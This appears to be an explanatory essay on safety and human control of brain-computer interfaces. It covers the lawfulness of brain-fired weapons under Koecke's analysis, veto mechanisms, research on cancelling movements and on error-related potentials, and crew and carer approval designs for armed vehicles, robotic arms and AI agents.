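| Moving a cursor and typing | Trial participants do this, one of them for up to 17 hours a day |
| Moving a robotic arm | A trial participant has fed himself |
| Directing an AI agent, making phone calls | Prototypes tested with one person |
| Sale to patients | Neuralink has no approval; a pivotal trial is planned |
| Firing a weapon | Hypothetical designs and forecasts |

### Two brain-fired weapons

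Koecke describes a hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun. In the active version, a soldier looks around through its camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. In the reactive version, he watches a rapid series of images of the surroundings, and the gun fires as soon as his brain responds to one of them as a target.

States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Koecke asks whether each version lets the soldier distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. She finds the active version lawful because the soldier can hesitate and look again. In an example she borrows, a man out of uniform fires a rifle near some soldiers because a wolf has taken one of his goats. A soldier using the active version might notice the wolf, but the reactive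 version could fire at the man before the soldier had thought about it.

In a 2017 experiment by Marathe and colleagues, which Koecke cites, participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare those without. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Suppose a reactive weapon scans a street with 95 unarmed people and 5 armed ones, and misidentifies 5% of each group. It would shoot about five unarmed people and five armed ones.

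An army could try to justify the reactive weapon by testing it in advance. The soldier would go through simulated attacks and later judge the same scenes consciously. If his judgements nearly always matched his brain's responses, the army would accept the weapon. Koecke rejects this "out-of-the-loop" standard because the law requires constant care during operations, and because an obvious precaution is available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. She instead applies an "on-the-loop" standard, based on a model by the legal scholar Kwik, with three requirements:

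- The soldier must understand the mission, the weapon and the situations in which his own responses go wrong.
- He must be able to choose when the weapon is suitable and when to leave it off.
- During the operation, he must be able to adjust its limits, supervise each attack and abort it.

Koecke thinks the reactive weapon can meet all of these requirements except the ability to abort an attack. The signal that fires the gun is also the earliest sign of the soldier's response, so the soldier has no time to intervene. He can withdraw from the BCI at any time, but this stops only later shots. A cap on how many targets the gun may shoot in a given time, which Koecke mentions as an adjustable setting, would limit the harm done before the soldier could switch it off.

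Some neuroscientists would question whether the brain's response comes before awareness, because they treat a similar signal at about 300 milliseconds as a sign that awareness has begun. This makes little difference to Koecke's conclusion, because a soldier who became aware of the target just as the gun fired would still be too late to stop the shot.

Supporters of the reactive weapon could object that an army without it would be too slow. Koecke replies that a ban would bind both sides, and that an army can't use a pace of combat it helped to create to justify the weapon. Her reply is weaker if the enemy breaks the law or uses autonomous weapons that need no soldier. Speed alone would also give an army little reason to use a soldier's brain. Koecke accepts the claim that the brain responds to a target faster than any computer, but image-recognition software can classify a picture in far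 less than 250 milliseconds.

Gregor Noll, another legal scholar, goes further, arguing that nobody can apply the law of war unconsciously because weighing civilian harm requires reasoning in language. Koecke doesn't rely on this argument, since soldiers under fire don't deliberate over each shot either. She acknowledges that other lawyers might judge precautions attack by attack, in which case the reactive weapon would not be unlawful in itself.

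### A veto that belongs to the user

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues proposed in *Help, hope, and hype* (2017) that every semi-autonomous system controlled by brain signals should include some form of veto. They were mainly concerned with robotic limbs for paralysed people, and their example is an override triggered by voluntary eye movements. The user could use it to stop a robotic hand that began to close on the wrong object.

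A veto by eye movement doesn't depend on the decoder that misread the original command, so the same error is less likely to affect both. But some people with complete paralysis can't move their eyes. They may depend on a BCI more than anyone else, and they would need another way to stop it.

A veto could also make the user liable for not using it, as a driver may be responsible for failing to brake. That seems fair if she can see a slow arm moving towards somebody, but not if the movement ends before she can react. Clausen and colleagues say safe and legal use would depend on how reliable the veto signal is and whether the veto can work in the circumstances.

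They also think a user might be negligent in choosing a risky task, such as picking up a baby with a robot she can't control well. They compare this to a driver who knowingly fails to take epilepsy medicine properly and then has a seizure at the wheel. Manufacturers would also have duties, such as designing the device safely and warning of its risks.

A device that records everything could help a court tell a malfunction from misuse, but the recording would come too late to stop either. Clausen and colleagues warn that such recording would invade the user's privacy and might be discriminatory, because nobody records other people's movements in this way.

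Only the user can operate the eye-movement veto. Other people need their own control, such as a stop button on the robotic arm, so that a carer can step in if the hand grips too tightly. If the button worked by radio, it would need protection from hackers, who could otherwise use it to disable the arm.

A brain-controlled weapon would be harder for another person to take over than to stop. Koecke points out that anyone can fire a captured rifle, but a brain-controlled weapon works only through the operator linked to it. A co-pilot can take the controls from a captain, but unless the weapon's designers added manual controls, a comrade without a linked implant could at most veto the operator's action by cutting the connection.

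### Cancelling a movement

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how late people can stop themselves after starting to do something. They had volunteers play a "duel" against a computer. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) describe the experiment, which had ten participants, in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*.

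Participants could press a floor button with a foot at any time. Pressing it while a light was green won a point, and pressing it after the light turned red lost one. At first the light turned red at random. Then the computer used signals from the participant's scalp to predict the press and turn the light red before it happened. It looked for the readiness potential, a slow signal that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement.

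Participants won about two-thirds of the trials when the red light came on at random, but only about a third when the computer was predicting their movements. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before a movement would have started, they could cancel the movement entirely. After that they couldn't help starting, but in roughly 15% of the prediction trials they began to move but stopped before pressing the button.

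When a participant didn't move, the computer might have raised a false alarm, but a separate brain signal suggested that in at least some of these trials the person had been preparing to move. The point of no return also varies from one movement to the next, and *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds.

*Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports another experiment with ten people, which measured their muscle activity while they tried to stop themselves pressing a key. Stopping took about 216 milliseconds. In about half of the successful attempts, the finger muscles had already started to respond, but too weakly to press the key.

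People moving their own bodies therefore have a last chance to stop after the movement has begun. A BCI that acted on the readiness potential would remove that chance, and might carry out a movement that the person could still have cancelled. Training might not solve the problem. *Suppress Me if You Can* found no evidence that participants could control their readiness potentials, even though they tried to make them as small as possible and received feedback after every movement.

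Blankertz and colleagues conclude that no critical action should be triggered this way. But the experiments involved arbitrary movements with little at stake. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* notes that some recent studies did not find the readiness potential before more deliberate choices. The 200-millisecond figure therefore can't show how long a soldier would have to change his mind about firing.

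Early signals can still be useful when a mistake does little harm. Blankertz and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 18 people followed another car at 100 km/h and had to brake when it did. Detecting the intention to brake from brain and muscle signals could save an estimated 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of stopping distance. But the driver might change her mind and steer around the obstacle instead. A car could use the early signal to tighten the seat belts, which would do little harm if she didn't brake.

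An active BCI gives some protection against impulsive commands because imagining a button press takes deliberate effort. But that effort may shrink with practice. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink's participants start by trying to move a hand, and after a few minutes they no longer think about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. This makes the implant much more pleasant to use, but it may also leave less time for second thoughts.

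### When the brain registers a mistake

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a signal called an error-related potential. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and concluded that computers can detect this signal from a single occurrence and use it to correct machines. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* distinguishes corrective use, where the machine corrects the action, from adaptive use, where it becomes less likely to repeat the error. The signal looks similar in people with and without spinal cord injuries, so it could help paralysed users who can't easily reach a stop button.

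Detection of error-related potentials is still unreliable. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) includes 13 studies of people working with robots, in which average accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In most cases the researchers had staged the robot's mistakes.

Suppose a robot makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions and the detector is 87.2% accurate on both right and wrong actions. The detector would catch about 9 of the mistakes but also stop about 127 correct actions, or roughly 15 false vetoes for each mistake caught. That may be acceptable if a false veto only makes a robotic arm pause for a second.

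The error signal is much less useful against an impulsive command. The machine has done what the user wanted at that moment, so the signal may not appear until he regrets it. And because he has to notice the mistake first, the signal can't stop an action that is already over, such as a shot.

*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains that error signals also arise when a person merely watches a machine make a mistake. In principle, a second crew member's brain signals could therefore be used to register an objection even if rank kept her from speaking. But she would have to see the mistake while there was still time to correct it. Her brain might also respond this way to a surprising but correct action, and the machine would then stop that action even though she had not chosen to object.

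### A crew of two

Suppose a gunner controls an armed vehicle with an active BCI while a commander sits beside him. The BCI removes several cues that the commander could have seen or heard if the gunner used manual controls. Designers could replace most of these cues.

| With manual controls | With a BCI | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A hand moves towards a control | The gunner sits still | A light or moving lever that shows the decoded command |
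| The gunner says what he is about to do | The command is silent | A synthetic voice that announces it |
| He hesitates | The decoder issues a command or doesn't | A display of how certain the decoder is |
| Moving takes time | The command may take effect sooner | A fixed delay |
| The commander can grab the control | Only the gunner's brain operates it | A stop button, or a switch she must press first |

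A moving lever would work like the linked control columns in a cockpit. It would also show the gunner when the decoder had misread him. Neuralink's engineers have built a live display of the strength and distribution of a user's brain signals to help improve the decoder, but a colleague would need to see the command in plain words, such as "fire at the left vehicle".

Designers would have to choose how early to show a command to the commander. If the display included every action the gunner was considering, it would expose the gunner's private thoughts. It would also show many actions the gunner was about to reject, so the commander might start to ignore it. Showing only commands that the decoder had accepted would largely avoid these problems, but the commander could then stop a command only if the machine waited before carrying it out.

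If a colleague needs time to stop an action, a faster command brings almost no benefit, because the delay would have to be much longer than the time the BCI saves. Suppose the gunner's hand needs 0.5 seconds to press a button and the BCI needs 0.2, saving 0.3 seconds. The commander has to notice the display, understand it and press stop, and drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average just to begin responding. With a four-second delay, the brain-controlled gun would fire after 4.2 seconds, while a hand-operated gun without a delay would fire after 0.5.

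The crew could instead require the commander to approve the gunner's command, as a Minuteman crew normally needs a second launch vote. She should approve it with an ordinary switch, because if they both used the same decoding software, a single fault could produce both the command and the approval. She would also need her own view of the target to judge whether the gunner's decision was right. Without it, she could check only that the software had decoded his command correctly.

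Koecke considers only the operator's own veto. Requiring a second soldier's approval would put a conscious decision back between the brain's response and the shot, which might answer her main objection to the reactive weapon. It would also remove the speed the weapon was built for.

Passive BCIs monitor a person without taking commands. Gielas suggests that they could detect when one soldier is mentally overloaded and pass a decision to another who is less stressed. The second soldier might judge better, but he might also be calm because he hadn't noticed the danger. Both would need to know immediately who was in control. Pilots ensure this by announcing the handover aloud.

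### Soldiers and patients

The military case for speed is stronger for evasion than for attack. Gielas gives the example of a system that detects a soldier's intention to manoeuvre and starts evasive action before he has moved. A colleague would rarely have time to object anyway, and an unnecessary swerve usually does less harm than a wrong shot. One option Gielas discusses is to ban BCIs from directly controlling weapons while allowing other uses. A 1995 treaty protocol similarly banned lasers designed specifically to blind people, but not other military lasers. Compliance with a BCI ban of this kind would be hard to verify, because a software change might be enough to connect a permitted BCI to a gun.

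Without a BCI, a paralysed person often cannot reach for things herself and has to wait for somebody else, even to eat or drink. If she had a robotic arm controlled by a BCI but a carer had to approve every movement, she would lose much of the independence the arm gave her. A stop button within the carer's reach would interfere less, and it could work well because such an arm can move slowly enough for the carer to react.

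A speech BCI also lets a person who has lost the ability to speak challenge other people again. According to Neuralink, one trial participant produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with an error rate of 5.8%. This is an early result from one person, but at that speed a user could tell a carer to stop before the carer finished a task.

AI agents need more caution than robotic arms, because a misread command could send money or a private message in a moment. The agent could show the user what it was about to do and wait for approval. Approving with an eye movement would be safer for users who can make one, because the decoder that misread the command might also misread the approval. Users could also choose to have a relative approve large payments, as some people already do with a joint bank account.
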